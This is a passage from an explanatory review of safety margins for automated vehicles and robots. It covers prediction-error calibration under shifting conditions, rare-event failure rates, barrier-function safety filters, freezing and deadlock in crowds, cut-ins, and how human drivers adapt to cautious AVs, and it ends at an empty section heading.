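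A margin can meet its long-run average target and still fail often just after conditions change. Suppose the gusts begin suddenly and all the calibration errors were recorded before they started. A margin with a target failure rate of 10 per cent then fails about 30 per cent of the time. On average, the update rule needs about 60 predictions to bring this down to 22 per cent and about 140 to bring it below 15 per cent. The rule widens the margin only after misses, which are what the margin is meant to prevent.

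Stricter targets cause a different problem. With a target of 1 in 1,000 and the same step size, a single miss pushes αₜ below zero. The margin is then infinite for about the next 800 predictions, and a vehicle that kept that margin could not move. A smaller step avoids this but makes the rule slower to react.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock market volatility. It performed well for all 12 stocks they examined, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed method failed. But they measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days, and an average over that many days would hide a bad first week.

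### Allowing for a shift in advance

A robust margin allows in advance for errors to change after calibration. The developer assumes that the new errors will stay within some distance r of the calibration errors, and sets the margin for the worst case in that range. In the simplest version, a developer who assumes that no error will grow by more than 0.3 metres adds 0.3 metres to the margin. Choosing r is difficult for the same reason as choosing the limits in RSS, because a large value makes the system less permissive and a small one may be wrong.

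In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) try to make a small r sufficient. Their software measures a feature of the current conditions, such as traffic density, and a generative model produces synthetic prediction errors for those conditions. They calculate the margin from these errors and add an allowance for the generative model's inaccuracy.

The test used a simulated two-lane corridor, where a vehicle had to get past two others. In ten test environments, the other two moved slightly faster than in the calibration data and headed for destinations that differed by increasing amounts. The software measured one condition, how fast those two moved sideways. When the vehicle planned its route once and then followed it, a margin from the original conditions frequently led to collisions, and a margin from synthetic errors without the extra allowance led to some. Two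 versions with the allowance were almost perfectly safe and met the 90 per cent coverage target in all ten environments.

Replanning at every step made the weaker margins safer too, even where their coverage had fallen. A vehicle that takes new measurements an eighth of a second later can correct a bad prediction in time, so a broken statistical guarantee does not always lead to a collision.

The method could handle the kind of shifts used in this test. The generative model had trained on five of the ten environments, and four of the other five lay between two that it had trained on. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know r without some prior knowledge, and they estimate it from data collected in the new conditions or in similar ones. The measured quantity also has to be the one that matters. Traffic density, for example, would not reveal that pedestrians have learned to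 step out in front of AVs. The method is also slow. Generating enough synthetic errors makes each planning step take up to half a second, which is four times the simulator's time step and long enough for a car at 25 metres per second to travel 12.5 metres.

### How rare must a miss be?

A coverage target of 90 per cent is convenient for experiments but far too low for driving on roads. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, found that almost all existing work allowed failure rates of 0.001 or more. At a rate of 0.001 per ten-second plan, an AV would have a violation about every three hours. They estimate that the equivalent rate for human drivers is below one in ten million, and argue that AVs need a rate of one in 100 million. At that rate, a single vehicle in constant use would have a violation about once in 32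 years, and a fleet with 10,000 vehicles on the road at once would have one about every 28 hours.

The comparison with human drivers is somewhat harsh, because a car that leaves its predicted region hits the AV only if the AV is in the way. Cheng and colleagues also accept that engineers seldom demand such a low failure rate from one component, because several independent components can achieve it together. They consider independence plausible for sensors but not for predictions of human behaviour. A prediction margin that is the only safeguard must therefore achieve that rate alone.

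To see whether any method could meet it, they used highD, a dataset of vehicle movements that drones recorded above German motorways. They gave every method two advantages. The test situations closely matched ones in the training data, so there was no distribution shift, and the software knew in advance which lane each driver was heading for.

The bell curve was about right for failure rates of 1 in 100 or higher. Below that it was highly inaccurate, and combining up to four bell curves did not help. The region for a failure rate of about one in ten million extended into the neighbouring lanes, because drivers occasionally swerve, so an AV that stayed out of it would find it hard to drive alongside other vehicles.

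Methods that estimate the boundary from the data avoid assuming a curve, but they have too few examples of rare events. Cheng and colleagues found that predicting an event ten times as rare took about ten times as much data. If that trend continues, predicting a one-in-100-million event would require trillions of kilometres of recorded driving. US cars and lorries drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018. The projection extends far beyond the study's data, but it agrees with a theoretical lower bound on the number of examples needed. Conformal prediction has the same limitation, since it needs almost 100 million calibration errors for that target.

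### Heavy tails

The bell curve fails because human driving has heavy tails, meaning that extreme behaviour is much more common than the everyday spread suggests. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this in data from the United States, Europe and China in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*. A neural network predicted each vehicle's next acceleration and the standard deviation of its own error. On average, the real acceleration was more than five of those standard deviations from the prediction about 71,000 times as often as a bell curve implies.

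Heavy tails may not explain all of that. If the comparison is with a standard bell curve, the ratio means that about 4 per cent of accelerations were beyond five standard deviations. By Chebyshev's inequality, no distribution can have more than 4 per cent of its values that far from the mean if the standard deviation is correct. The network probably also underestimated the spread in some datasets. Either problem has the same effect on a vehicle that relies on the network's estimate.

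Chen and colleagues propose a different curve, in which the chance of a deviation larger than s standard deviations is

δ = (1 + s/a)^(1/k)

where a is positive and k is negative, and both come from the data. Its estimates for deviations beyond five standard deviations were on average close to the observed frequencies. AVs also showed heavy tails, although several of the AV datasets record adaptive cruise control, which is only driver assistance.

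The fitted values vary widely between sites, even between motorways in the same country. At one of the German motorway sites, the curve for acceleration along the road gives a margin of about 8 standard deviations for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. At another it gives about 26, while a bell curve would give 3.3 at both. A margin from the first site would be much too small at the second. For rare enough events, the curve predicts accelerations that no car can produce, so a developer would have to combine it with physical limits.

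Cheng and colleagues suggest moving away from pure statistics by setting rules that road users must follow, such as not pretending to yield and then speeding up. Such rules would limit behaviour without requiring trillions of kilometres of data. But the guarantee would hold only while people followed the rules, which is also the weakness of RSS.

### The vehicle's own effect on the data

People respond to how the AV drives, unlike wind and ice. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem. Suppose a developer records pedestrians crossing in front of a slow car and calculates a margin from those recordings. If the margin is small, the car can drive faster. But pedestrians react differently to a faster car, so the recordings no longer describe their behavior. New recordings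 would give a different margin, which would change how the car drives again.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, simulated this with vehicles that predict and avoid each other. They compared a margin calibrated once, on 1,000 runs, with one recalibrated over four rounds of 250 runs while the predictor was also retrained. Only one vehicle used a margin in the two-vehicle test, while all three did in the three-vehicle test. A run succeeded if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds and nobody collided.

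| Test | Margin | Predictions missed | Runs with a collision | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, 15% target | None | – | 43% | 57% |
| | Calibrated once | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| | Recalibrated | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97% |
| Three vehicles, 10% target | None | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| | Calibrated once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| | Recalibrated | 7.1% | 0% | 97% |

The one-off margin was far too large in the test with two vehicles, and some runs ended in deadlock. It was too small in the test with three, where the vehicles were outside their predicted regions four times as often as the target allowed. A developer therefore cannot assume that other road users' reactions will make an old margin either safer or more dangerous. The tests differ in two ways, so they do not show whether the extra vehicle or the extra margins caused the reversal.

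Recalibration improved the success rate in both tests, but in the two-vehicle test it also led to a few collisions that the over-cautious margin had avoided. Binny and Dixit prove that the process settles if each change in the margin leads to a smaller change in the next one. But when they recalibrated without retraining the predictor in the three-vehicle test, the margins began to change again after seeming to settle. The intermediate rounds can also be unsafe. In the first round of the two-vehicle test, 3 per cent of runs ended in a collision, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

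Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues designed their method to keep every round safe. The car starts with a margin large enough for any way of driving that the developer permits. After each round, the developer calculates a new margin from the recordings and adds an allowance for how people may react to the next change in the car's driving. Suppose the recordings support a margin of 1.2 metres, and pedestrians move at most 0.5 metres further from their predicted path for each 1 m/s² change in the car's acceleration. If the new plan changes the acceleration by up to 0.4 m/s², the allowance is 0.2 metres and the margin becomes 1.4 metres.

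The guarantees reportedly held in two case studies, one with a car and a pedestrian and one with a quadcopter. The method requires a known limit on how strongly people react, and assumes that small changes in driving cause only small changes in people's behaviour. This assumption may not hold for a pedestrian deciding whether to cross, because a slightly slower car can lead them to step onto the road instead of waiting.

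The same problem arises as a fleet's share of traffic, its penetration rate, rises. Reaction times, following distances and lane changes may differ between mostly human traffic and traffic with many AVs. Yu, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, warn that a model trained at one penetration rate may therefore fail at another. For this reason they built a traffic simulator that takes the rate as an input, but they did not measure how much a change in the rate affects a safety margin.

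If only the proportions of human drivers and AVs changed, a developer could correct for the change by reweighting the old data. Barber and colleagues describe an earlier method that does this, provided the same situation still leads to the same behaviour. Reweighting would not be enough if people drive differently when many of the cars around them are automated. Whether they do is a question for the evidence on human responses. Recalibration can follow such changes, but while a fleet is growing, the latest data always come from a smaller fleet than the one that will use the new margin.

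## Can a cautious vehicle always keep its margin and still move?

A safety margin of the right size protects a vehicle only while the vehicle can keep it. Brakes have limits, other people move into the gap, and the vehicle needs to reach its destination. In some situations no available action preserves the margin, and in others the vehicle can preserve it only by standing still.

### A filter on the planned action

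In many automated systems, one program plans the driving and a second, called a safety filter, corrects it. A popular type of safety filter uses a control barrier function, which is a function h of the system's state that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a car that must keep a two-second gap, h can be the gap in metres minus twice the speed in metres per second. At 25 metres per second and 60 metres behind the car ahead, h is 60 − 50, or 10 metres.

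The filter limits how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

Here k, the gain, is a positive number that the engineers choose. With a gain of 0.5 per second, h may fall at up to 5 metres per second when it is 10 metres, at up to 2 metres per second when it is 4 metres, and not at all when it is zero. A car that starts with a positive h and always obeys the inequality therefore never loses its margin. If h is negative, the right-hand side is positive, and the car must restore the margin at least at that rate.

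The filter picks the action closest to the planned one among all actions that satisfy the inequality. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) expresses this as the smallest squared difference between the two actions. Suppose the car in the example is catching up with a leader that travels at 20 metres per second. The gap is already shrinking by 5 metres per second, so the filter changes a planned acceleration of 1 metre per second squared to zero. If the gap were 54 metres, the car would have to brake at 1.5 metres per second squared. If the planned braking is already harder than that, the filter changes nothing.

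In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed this framework with cars in mind. Their calculation relaxes a performance goal, such as a chosen speed, whenever it conflicts with the safety condition.

The basic condition, as *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) states it, applies to a system without disturbances. A robust version allows for gusts, slopes or measurement errors that make h fall faster than the model predicts, by up to some limit w:

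predicted rate of change of h ≥ −k × h + w

If the leader's measured speed may be 1 metre per second too high, w is 1. The filter then brakes 0.5 metres per second squared harder than before, and at a steady speed the car must stay 2 metres further back. Choosing w is as difficult as choosing any other bound on future errors.

### When no action is allowed

The guarantee depends on the filter always being able to find an action. According to *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2024), the main difficulties in using such a filter are finding a valid barrier function h and respecting the machine's limits.

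If the leader swerves aside and reveals a stationary car 60 metres ahead, the gap shrinks at 25 metres per second. With a gain of 0.5, the inequality requires braking at 10 metres per second squared. If the car can manage only 8, the filter has no solution, even though full braking would stop the car with 21 metres to spare and keep h positive throughout. The gain was too strict here, and with a gain of 1 the filter would have had a solution until the car stopped. On a wet road that allows only 5 metres per second squared, no gain can prevent a collision, and the car hits the obstacle at 18 km/h even with full braking.

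*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to tell these two cases apart. It derives the states in which a filter has a solution, the smallest gain that works, and the conflicts that no gain can remove. The results cover systems with linear equations of motion, but tyres near the limit of their grip do not behave linearly.

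Two constraints can also conflict when each is easy to satisfy alone. A car 1.9 metres wide that must stay 1.5 metres from a cyclist on its right and 1 metre from a lorry on its left needs a gap of 4.4 metres. If the lorry drifts over and leaves only 4 metres, the car cannot keep both distances. The usual remedy is a slack variable, which allows a constraint to be violated but adds a penalty for it. The calculation then always produces an action, but if the slack applies to a safety constraint, the action may be unsafe.

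### The freezing robot problem

In a crowd, a planner can have no permitted path left while there is still plenty of space. Suppose a robot predicts a pedestrian's position from their current speed, and the error in that speed has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second. The region that contains the pedestrian with 95 per cent probability is about 1.2 metres wide after one second and 6 metres wide after five, so a planner that must avoid the whole region would treat a single pedestrian as blocking a six-metre corridor.

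*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem, in which the planner judges every path forward unsafe once the surroundings are complex enough. The robot then stops or makes needless evasive manoeuvres, although a usable path typically exists.

Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that even perfect prediction would not let a robot always keep its margin and still move. If the robot knows exactly where everyone will walk, each additional person still fills more of a fixed area, so the best remaining path gets longer or closer to somebody. Uncertainty can only make that path worse. The planner finds no opening in a row of people walking shoulder to shoulder, even if they would make room for someone coming the other way, because it mistakenly treats their paths as independent of the robot's.

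A planner could instead assume that everyone will give way, but Trautman rejects this because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. He predicts all the paths jointly, treating the robot as one more member of the crowd. The software estimates a range of likely paths for each person and the robot, then lowers the probability of any combination in which two of them come close together. The robot takes the first step of its own path in the most probable combination, observes what people do, and repeats the calculation. If somebody keeps walking straight at it, the new observations gradually outweigh the expectation that the person will yield, and the robot goes around them.

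Trautman first tested this on video of pedestrians outside a university building in Zurich. In each of ten runs, the planner received the start and destination of a person who had walked through the crowd. The joint planner's paths averaged 370 pixels long, compared with 378 for the real pedestrians and 403 for a planner that predicted each person separately. The separate planner usually went around the outside of the crowd. It kept farther from people on average, but it also had the closest approach of any run, at 8 pixels, which is less than a person's shoulder width of about 13 pixels. Because the people in the video could not react to a simulated robot, and the real pedestrian had already opened the gap, the test showed only that the joint planner predicted the gap.

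### A live test in a cafeteria

Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, then sent a real robot six metres across a university cafeteria at lunchtime and collected 488 runs. A run counted as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, at which point an operator stopped the robot.

The planner that predicted each person's movement separately was unsafe in 63 per cent of its runs. The joint planner was unsafe in 28 per cent, or 19 per cent with a better model of where people were heading. The separate planner was less safe because it tried to stay away from people. It found few safe paths through the crowd and tried to creep along the walls, where the robot could not steer precisely enough to avoid collisions.

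A third, much simpler planner is the clearest case of a conservative policy that keeps its margin by not doing its task. It drove straight ahead at the fastest speed it calculated to be safe, up to 0.3 metres per second, and stopped if no speed was safe. It was safe in every run, as its designers intended, but at densities above 0.55 people per square metre it did not move until the crowd thinned out.

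Every autonomous planner, with or without joint prediction, consistently failed above 0.8 people per square metre, where people stood almost shoulder to shoulder. People who steered the robot by remote control did better than the software at all densities, which suggests that the software could still be improved. The operator stayed within a few metres of the robot, and Trautman and colleagues acknowledge that this probably influenced the crowd.

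### When people do not cooperate

During one cafeteria run, a customer noticed that the robot was turning on the spot to find a clear path, and moved with it to stay in front. The researchers called this the "robot dance". It was harmless, but it shows how easily one person can block a robot whose planner depends on people making room.

Later work criticises that dependence. *Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation* (2024) argues that joint planners often assume cooperation, even though people and robots can only watch each other and cannot explicitly agree on who goes first. It proposes treating each person as an independent decision-maker and using game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. *SICNav* (2023) also does not assume that everyone cooperates. Its planner assumes that each person makes their own best short-term response to the robot,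 according to a standard rule for avoiding collisions. This is weaker than assuming cooperation, but it does not cover someone who blocks the robot for fun or has not seen it.

A planner may also keep its margin simply because people avoid the robot. In the *SICNav-Diffusion* (2025) experiments, results for one version of the planner suggested that people ran away from the robot or avoided coming close to it. Counting close encounters would not reveal this problem. The version that jointly predicted everyone's movements navigated best, although its predictions were not consistently the most accurate. Measuring prediction accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for testing the whole robot among people.

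Another approach is to avoid places where the robot could get stuck. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where pedestrians will leave the robot no way through, or where it would be in their way, and steers it around that zone in advance. The paper reports over 80 per cent less freezing than earlier methods in challenging scenarios. The robot needs another route, which a corridor or a single traffic lane may not provide.

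### Cut-ins

On a motorway, another driver can remove most of a vehicle's safety margin within a second or two by moving into the gap ahead of it. A common objection to cautious AVs is that long gaps invite this. Althoff and Lösch examined the objection in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, using a US government programme's recordings of 2,442 vehicles on a Los Angeles boulevard and 6,101 on a motorway on two mornings in June 2005.

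The safe distance for each vehicle was calculated twice, with a response time of 2 seconds for a human driver and 0.3 seconds for an AV. The AV drove exactly as the recorded human had, so only the response time changed. The table gives the share of gaps shorter than the safe distance, excluding gaps more than five times that distance.

| Situation | Road | Human driver | AV in the same place |
|---|---|---|---|
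| Ordinary driving | Boulevard | 52% | 3% |
| | Motorway | 61% | 1% |
| Just before a cut-in | Boulevard | 24% | 1% |
| | Motorway | 29% | 0% |
| Just after a cut-in | Boulevard | 48% | 11% |
| | Motorway | 79% | 14% |

About a quarter of the gaps that drivers moved into were already too short for the human driver behind to follow safely, so keeping a short gap does not prevent cut-ins. A fast response makes cut-ins much less dangerous, but in more than one in ten cases even an AV would have been too close afterwards.

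Althoff and Lösch conclude that AVs can keep a safe distance and still fit in with traffic. Their conclusion depends on the generous assumption that both vehicles can brake equally hard, at 8 metres per second squared. At 25 metres per second, an AV then needs only 7.5 metres (0.3 s × 25 m/s) behind a car at the same speed. The first worked RSS example required 40.5 metres at that speed, because the car in front might brake harder. Far more of the recorded gaps would be too short for an AV that kept the longer margin. The recorded drivers were all human and kept human following distances, so the data cannot show how many more people would cut in ahead of a vehicle that left 40 metres free.

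Suppose an AV needs a gap of 40.5 metres and a cut-in leaves it with 15. If it drives 2 metres per second slower than the car ahead, it takes about 13 seconds to recover the missing 25.5 metres. If drivers cut in more often than every 13 seconds, it never gets its full gap back.

The slower speed helps a little, because the RSS formula requires only about 31 metres when the AV is travelling at 23 metres per second behind a car at 25. The AV reaches that gap after about 8 seconds, but it has to wait the full 13 before it can return to the speed of the traffic. With a cut-in every ten seconds, it would be closer than the required distance for eight seconds out of ten. With one every seven seconds, it would never regain that distance, even though it always does what the rule requires and falls 1.2 kilometres behind the traffic every ten minutes.

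Braking harder would shorten the recovery but endanger the vehicles behind. The filter described earlier has the same problem. With the two-second rule and a gap of 15 metres at 25 metres per second, h is −35 metres. A gain of 0.5 requires braking at 8.75 metres per second squared, more than the example car can manage. A gain of 0.1 requires only 1.75, but leaves the car exposed for longer. Althoff and Lösch consider it unreasonable to brake fully after a reckless cut-in. They suggest that an AV could start slowing as soon as it detects another car moving over, which would make unsafe gaps less common but not eliminate them.

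### Deadlock

A cautious vehicle can also get stuck with its margin intact. Suppose a robot heads for a point directly behind a long wall. Its filter removes the part of each movement that would take it into the wall, so the robot moves sideways until it is opposite its goal. There, the whole movement points into the wall and the filter removes all of it. The robot stays there indefinitely, and h never becomes negative. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, as well as endless loops, in systems whose original controller would always reach the goal without the filter.

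Several agents can get stuck even without a wall in their way. In a deadlock, each agent waits for a change that can happen only if another agent moves. For example, two robots may meet at a doorway wide enough for one, each with a rule not to enter while another robot is within two metres of the doorway. If both stop a metre away from it, neither ever enters. More caution would not help, since both robots are already as cautious as they can be. A deadlock can also arise when only one vehicle is too cautious, as happened in some runs of Binny and Dixit's two-vehicle simulation.

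If all the agents are robots, their designers can give them a common rule. Trautman cites work by Jur van den Berg and others, who proved that robots programmed to jointly avoid each other do not collide and found that they also travel much more efficiently. Each robot can count on the others to do part of the avoiding, so none has to plan as though it were alone.

However, robots that are guaranteed not to collide can still get stuck. Two identical robots in symmetrical positions may make the same choice, so they need a way to break the tie. The robot with the lower serial number could go first, or each could wait for a random time. If each waits between 0 and 10 seconds and one needs a two-second lead, their waits will be too close together 36 per cent of the time, but the chance of this happening three times in a row is below 5 per cent.

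People have not agreed to any such rule. When Trautman and colleagues tried one of van den Berg's methods in the cafeteria, errors in tracking people made the robot behave erratically, and it failed to respond to a single person who walked straight at it. The method also assumes that everyone chooses their speed and direction in a specified way. A fleet from one company could share a rule, but it would still meet human drivers and perhaps another company's vehicles. (Robotaxis that block one another are a matter for the section on fleets.)

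### What less cautious planners gain

Recent planners are designed to recover some of the lost movement without giving up the margin entirely. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that cautious predictions, used as hard constraints, can leave a planner with no solution. Its software first plans with soft constraints, so that it always produces a path. Before the robot moves, the software checks that path and an emergency manoeuvre against strict margins, which adjust to recent prediction errors. In simulations and in tests on a four-legged robot, this method gave a favourable balance of collision avoidance, completed tasks and speed compared with other methods.

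With this approach, the robot can proceed only while it has an emergency manoeuvre that passes the check, so the difficulty becomes finding one. A walking robot can usually stop, but a car in fast traffic has fewer options. The adjustment also controls only the long-run average rate of prediction misses, as in Gibbs and Candès's method.

*Following Is All You Need* (2025) makes use of people's skill at getting through crowds. Its robot picks a person who is going its way and follows them. In one test scene, a robot with a conventional collision-avoidance method hit a bicycle and later had to stop until two pedestrians had passed. The robot that followed a person crossed safely, switching to an ordinary planner when it briefly lost sight of its leader. The method therefore depends on someone walking in the right direction, and it has the ordinary planner's weaknesses when nobody is.

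*Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that is more cautious when it is less certain what nearby drivers will do. The planner estimates how likely each driver is to speed up, slow down, change lanes or carry on, and measures how uncertain these estimates are, giving more weight to closer vehicles. During training, it judges each action by the worst outcome within a range of possible behaviour by those drivers. The range is narrow when uncertainty is low. When uncertainty is very high, the range can include everything the drivers might do, in which case the planner assumes the full worst case.

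In simulations of two-, three- and four-lane roads, this planner completed every run without a collision. A rule-based planner did too, but it took longer on the wider roads, averaging 34.7 time steps on three lanes compared with this planner's 31.6. Four other learning-based planners had success rates of 85 to 100 per cent.

The gain in speed disappeared when most of the other drivers were aggressive. The new planner then took 20.9 steps, compared with 19.5 for the rule-based planner and 18.2 for one of the learning-based planners. It still drove much more smoothly than either. When most drivers were cautious, it was the fastest of the three, at 11.4 steps. Less conservative planning therefore helped mainly when other drivers left room for it. The simulation also gave each human driver a fixed style, so none could learn to exploit the AV's tendency to slow down when it is unsure.

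## How do human drivers respond to cautious automated vehicles?

Unlike simulated drivers with a fixed style, real drivers can learn what to expect from an AV. Researchers call it behavioural adaptation when people drive differently around AVs than around each other. This adaptation matters for an AV that relies on its safety margin, because other drivers control much of that margin. The driver behind chooses how closely to follow, and a driver in the next lane chooses whether to pull in ahead.

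### Taking turns at all-way stops

At an all-way stop, no road has priority, so drivers must work out among themselves who goes first. Rahmani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, studied these junctions using recordings from sensors on Waymo and Lyft vehicles. The Waymo recordings come from six US cities and the Lyft recordings from a fleet of 20 cars in Palo Alto, California. Both companies' cars had roof sensors that set them apart from ordinary cars.

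An encounter counted as a conflict if the post-encroachment time (PET) was under 10 seconds and at least one vehicle changed its speed by more than 3 metres per second. An earlier study of similar data used a limit of 5 seconds, but many AVs that merged after a human driver waited longer than that. The wider limit produced 1,185 crossing conflicts, in which the two paths cross, and 1,424 merging conflicts, in which both vehicles end up in the same lane. Most of these were probably ordinary turn-taking, because the limit includes encounters in which the second vehicle arrives many seconds after the first has left.

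Besides PET and time to collision (TTC), Rahmani and colleagues calculated a maximum required deceleration for the vehicle that went second. The required deceleration at each moment is v²/(2d), where v is the vehicle's speed and d is its distance from the point where the paths meet. Braking at that rate would stop the vehicle just short of the point. The measure is the highest value before the first vehicle has passed. It describes how much braking the situation required, which may differ from how much the driver applied. The table shows the averages.

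| Conflict | Measure | Two human drivers | AV second, after a human | Human second, after an AV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, crossing | PET | 4.08 s | 5.33 s | 3.83 s |
| | Required deceleration | 0.53 m/s² | 0.39 m/s² | 0.69 m/s² |
| Waymo, merging | PET | 3.97 s | 4.73 s | 3.43 s |
| | Required deceleration | 0.58 m/s² | 0.38 m/s² | 0.89 m/s² |
| Lyft, crossing | PET | 4.68 s | 7.35 s | 3.85 s |
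| | Required deceleration | 0.61 m/s² | 0.65 m/s² | 0.88 m/s² |
| Lyft, merging | PET | 4.62 s | 7.08 s | 3.33 s |
| | Required deceleration | 0.59 m/s² | 0.54 m/s² | 0.85 m/s² |

In every comparison, AVs that went second left more time than human drivers did. The true averages for Lyft are probably higher, because the 10-second limit excludes the longest waits. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Autonomous Vehicle's Impact on Traffic* that Waymo vehicles were similarly cautious when following other cars, and judged them much safer than human drivers on near-miss measures.

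Human drivers did not leave extra time in return. They left 0.8 seconds less after a Lyft vehicle than after another human driver in crossings, and 1.3 seconds less in merges. The differences for Waymo were smaller and were significant in only one of four statistical tests. But required deceleration was clearly higher after both companies' AVs than after human drivers.

Braking was still gentle both before and after the increase. A car travelling at 4 metres per second must brake at 0.53 metres per second squared to stop within 15 metres, and at 0.69 to stop within 12. The highest average in the table, 0.89, is less than a quarter of the maximum comfortable braking in Hasuo's RSS example.

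### Did the drivers misread the AVs?

Rahmani and colleagues suggest that human drivers cannot tell whether a cautious AV is yielding or about to go, so they hesitate and slow down too late. This is a conjecture, because the recordings contain positions and speeds, but nobody asked the drivers what they expected or tracked where they were looking.

At least two other explanations fit the figures. The drivers may have understood the AV and driven closer to it because they trusted it to move on. Or the AV may have taken longer to clear the junction. Suppose a driver approaches at a steady 4 metres per second and is 15 metres from the crossing point when the vehicle ahead clears it. The maximum required deceleration is 0.53 metres per second squared. If the vehicle ahead clears the point half a second later, the driver is 2 metres closer and the figure rises to 0.62, even though the driver has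 done nothing different. The PET also falls by half a second.

A slow departure is plausible for Lyft's cars, which pulled away more gently than human drivers, but less so for Waymo's, which accelerated much as people do. In Waymo crossings, the PET was only a quarter of a second shorter after an AV. In this example, that would raise the required deceleration to 0.57, well short of the recorded 0.69. Human drivers therefore probably did approach differently in the Waymo crossings, but the recordings cannot show whether the reason was confusion or confidence.

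### Do people take advantage of AVs?

If an AV always yields, other drivers gain by going first. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites a game-theory analysis by Millard-Ball that predicts widespread exploitation for this reason.

Rahmani and colleagues looked for human drivers taking an AV's turn at all-way stops. They calculated, moment by moment, which vehicle would arrive first if both kept their current speed. If the AV is three seconds from the crossing point and the human driver is four seconds away, but the human goes first, the driver may have taken the AV's turn. On visual inspection, they found more of these reversals with Lyft vehicles than with Waymo vehicles. However, the order also reverses when an AV brakes early and the human then goes ahead, so the measure does not distinguish a driver who pushes in from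 one who enters a clear junction.

They also infer that people bullied Lyft's cars into braking, because the required deceleration for an AV that crossed second was 0.65 for Lyft and 0.39 for Waymo. But the figure was 0.61 when two human drivers met in the Lyft data, so people seem to have demanded about as much braking from Lyft's cars as from each other.

A field experiment in the Netherlands by Soni and colleagues provides more direct evidence. A person secretly drove a car that participants believed was automated, a setup known as the Wizard of Oz method. According to Alhuraish and colleagues, participants accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when they thought the other car was an AV, and Soni and colleagues attributed this to the AV's defensive driving. Rahmani and colleagues describe the same result more cautiously, as evidence that people could exploit AVs by merging abruptly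 in front of them.

Alhuraish and colleagues compared 706 cut-ins ahead of Waymo vehicles on public roads with 3,172 ahead of human drivers in the same recordings. The median gap between the car pulling in and the vehicle behind was 7.58 metres ahead of AVs and 9.57 metres ahead of human drivers. At similar speeds, the difference was almost as large (7.51 and 9.25 metres). About 68 per cent of the gaps ahead of AVs were under 10 metres, compared with 52 per cent ahead of human drivers. But gaps under 5 metres, the most dangerous category, were less common ahead of AVs (9 per cent compared with 14 per cent).

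Alhuraish and colleagues consider two explanations. Some drivers may deliberately exploit the AV, while others may have learned, correctly, that it brakes reliably and needs less room. As evidence of exploitation, they cite the larger speed difference of cars pulling in ahead of AVs, which they describe as a higher closing speed. That description seems to be mistaken. By their definition, the median car was 6.9 km/h faster than the AV behind it, so the gap was growing by almost 2 metres every second. In 91 per cent of the cut-ins ahead of AVs, the gap was not shrinking. A driver who pulls in 7.58 metres ahead of a slower vehicle has 9.5 metres a second later, so the decision may be reasonable rather than aggressive.

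Two of the reported distances are also inconsistent. The median of the smallest distance during the lane change is 12.1 metres, which is more than the median gap at the moment of entry. That is impossible if both are measured from bumper to bumper, as the definitions require. Until someone resolves this, the 2-metre difference is weak evidence.

The study also does not establish whether AVs attract more cut-ins than human drivers do. Its detector found 4.5 times as many cut-ins ahead of human drivers as ahead of AVs, but each recording contains one AV and often many other cars. If someone could have cut in ahead of more than about five of those cars, the AV had more cut-ins per vehicle.

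### Following an AV

Most research on adaptation concerns drivers who follow an AV. It usually reports time headway, which is slightly longer than the time gap because it includes the length of the vehicle ahead.

*Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2026) reports a simulator experiment at Delft. Participants followed a car that looked either automated or ordinary and, independently of its appearance, drove either like an AV or like a person. The researchers fitted a standard car-following model to each participant's driving. People kept shorter safe headways behind AVs than behind human-driven cars, and left less space when stationary.

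Several earlier studies that Reddy and colleagues review also found that human drivers follow AVs more closely than they follow other human drivers. In Waymo's recordings, Wen and colleagues measured a headway of 2.23 seconds behind AVs and 2.38 seconds behind human drivers, a difference of 3 metres at 20 metres per second.

De Zwart and colleagues found a much larger effect in a 2023 simulator experiment. Participants' median headway was 2.09 seconds with no AVs in the traffic, 1.70 when half the vehicles were AVs, and 1.35 when all were. But these AVs were not cautious, since they kept shorter headways than the human-driven cars and reacted faster. Participants also could not recognise them. They may have copied the traffic around them, or felt comfortable following closer because the car ahead matched their speed better. The experiment therefore supports the idea that drivers adapt to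 AVs in general, but it doesn't show that an AV's caution makes them follow more closely.

Aramrattana and colleagues tested AVs that kept longer gaps than human drivers and, again, were not recognisable as AVs. On the main motorway, participants' average headway rose from 3 to 3.5 seconds among these AVs. Near on-ramps it fell from 2.3 to 1.3 seconds, possibly because the right-hand lane was more congested. Cautious AVs may encourage longer gaps in free-flowing traffic and shorter ones where their caution causes a queue, but one experiment is not enough to establish this.

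### More automated trucks, fewer short gaps

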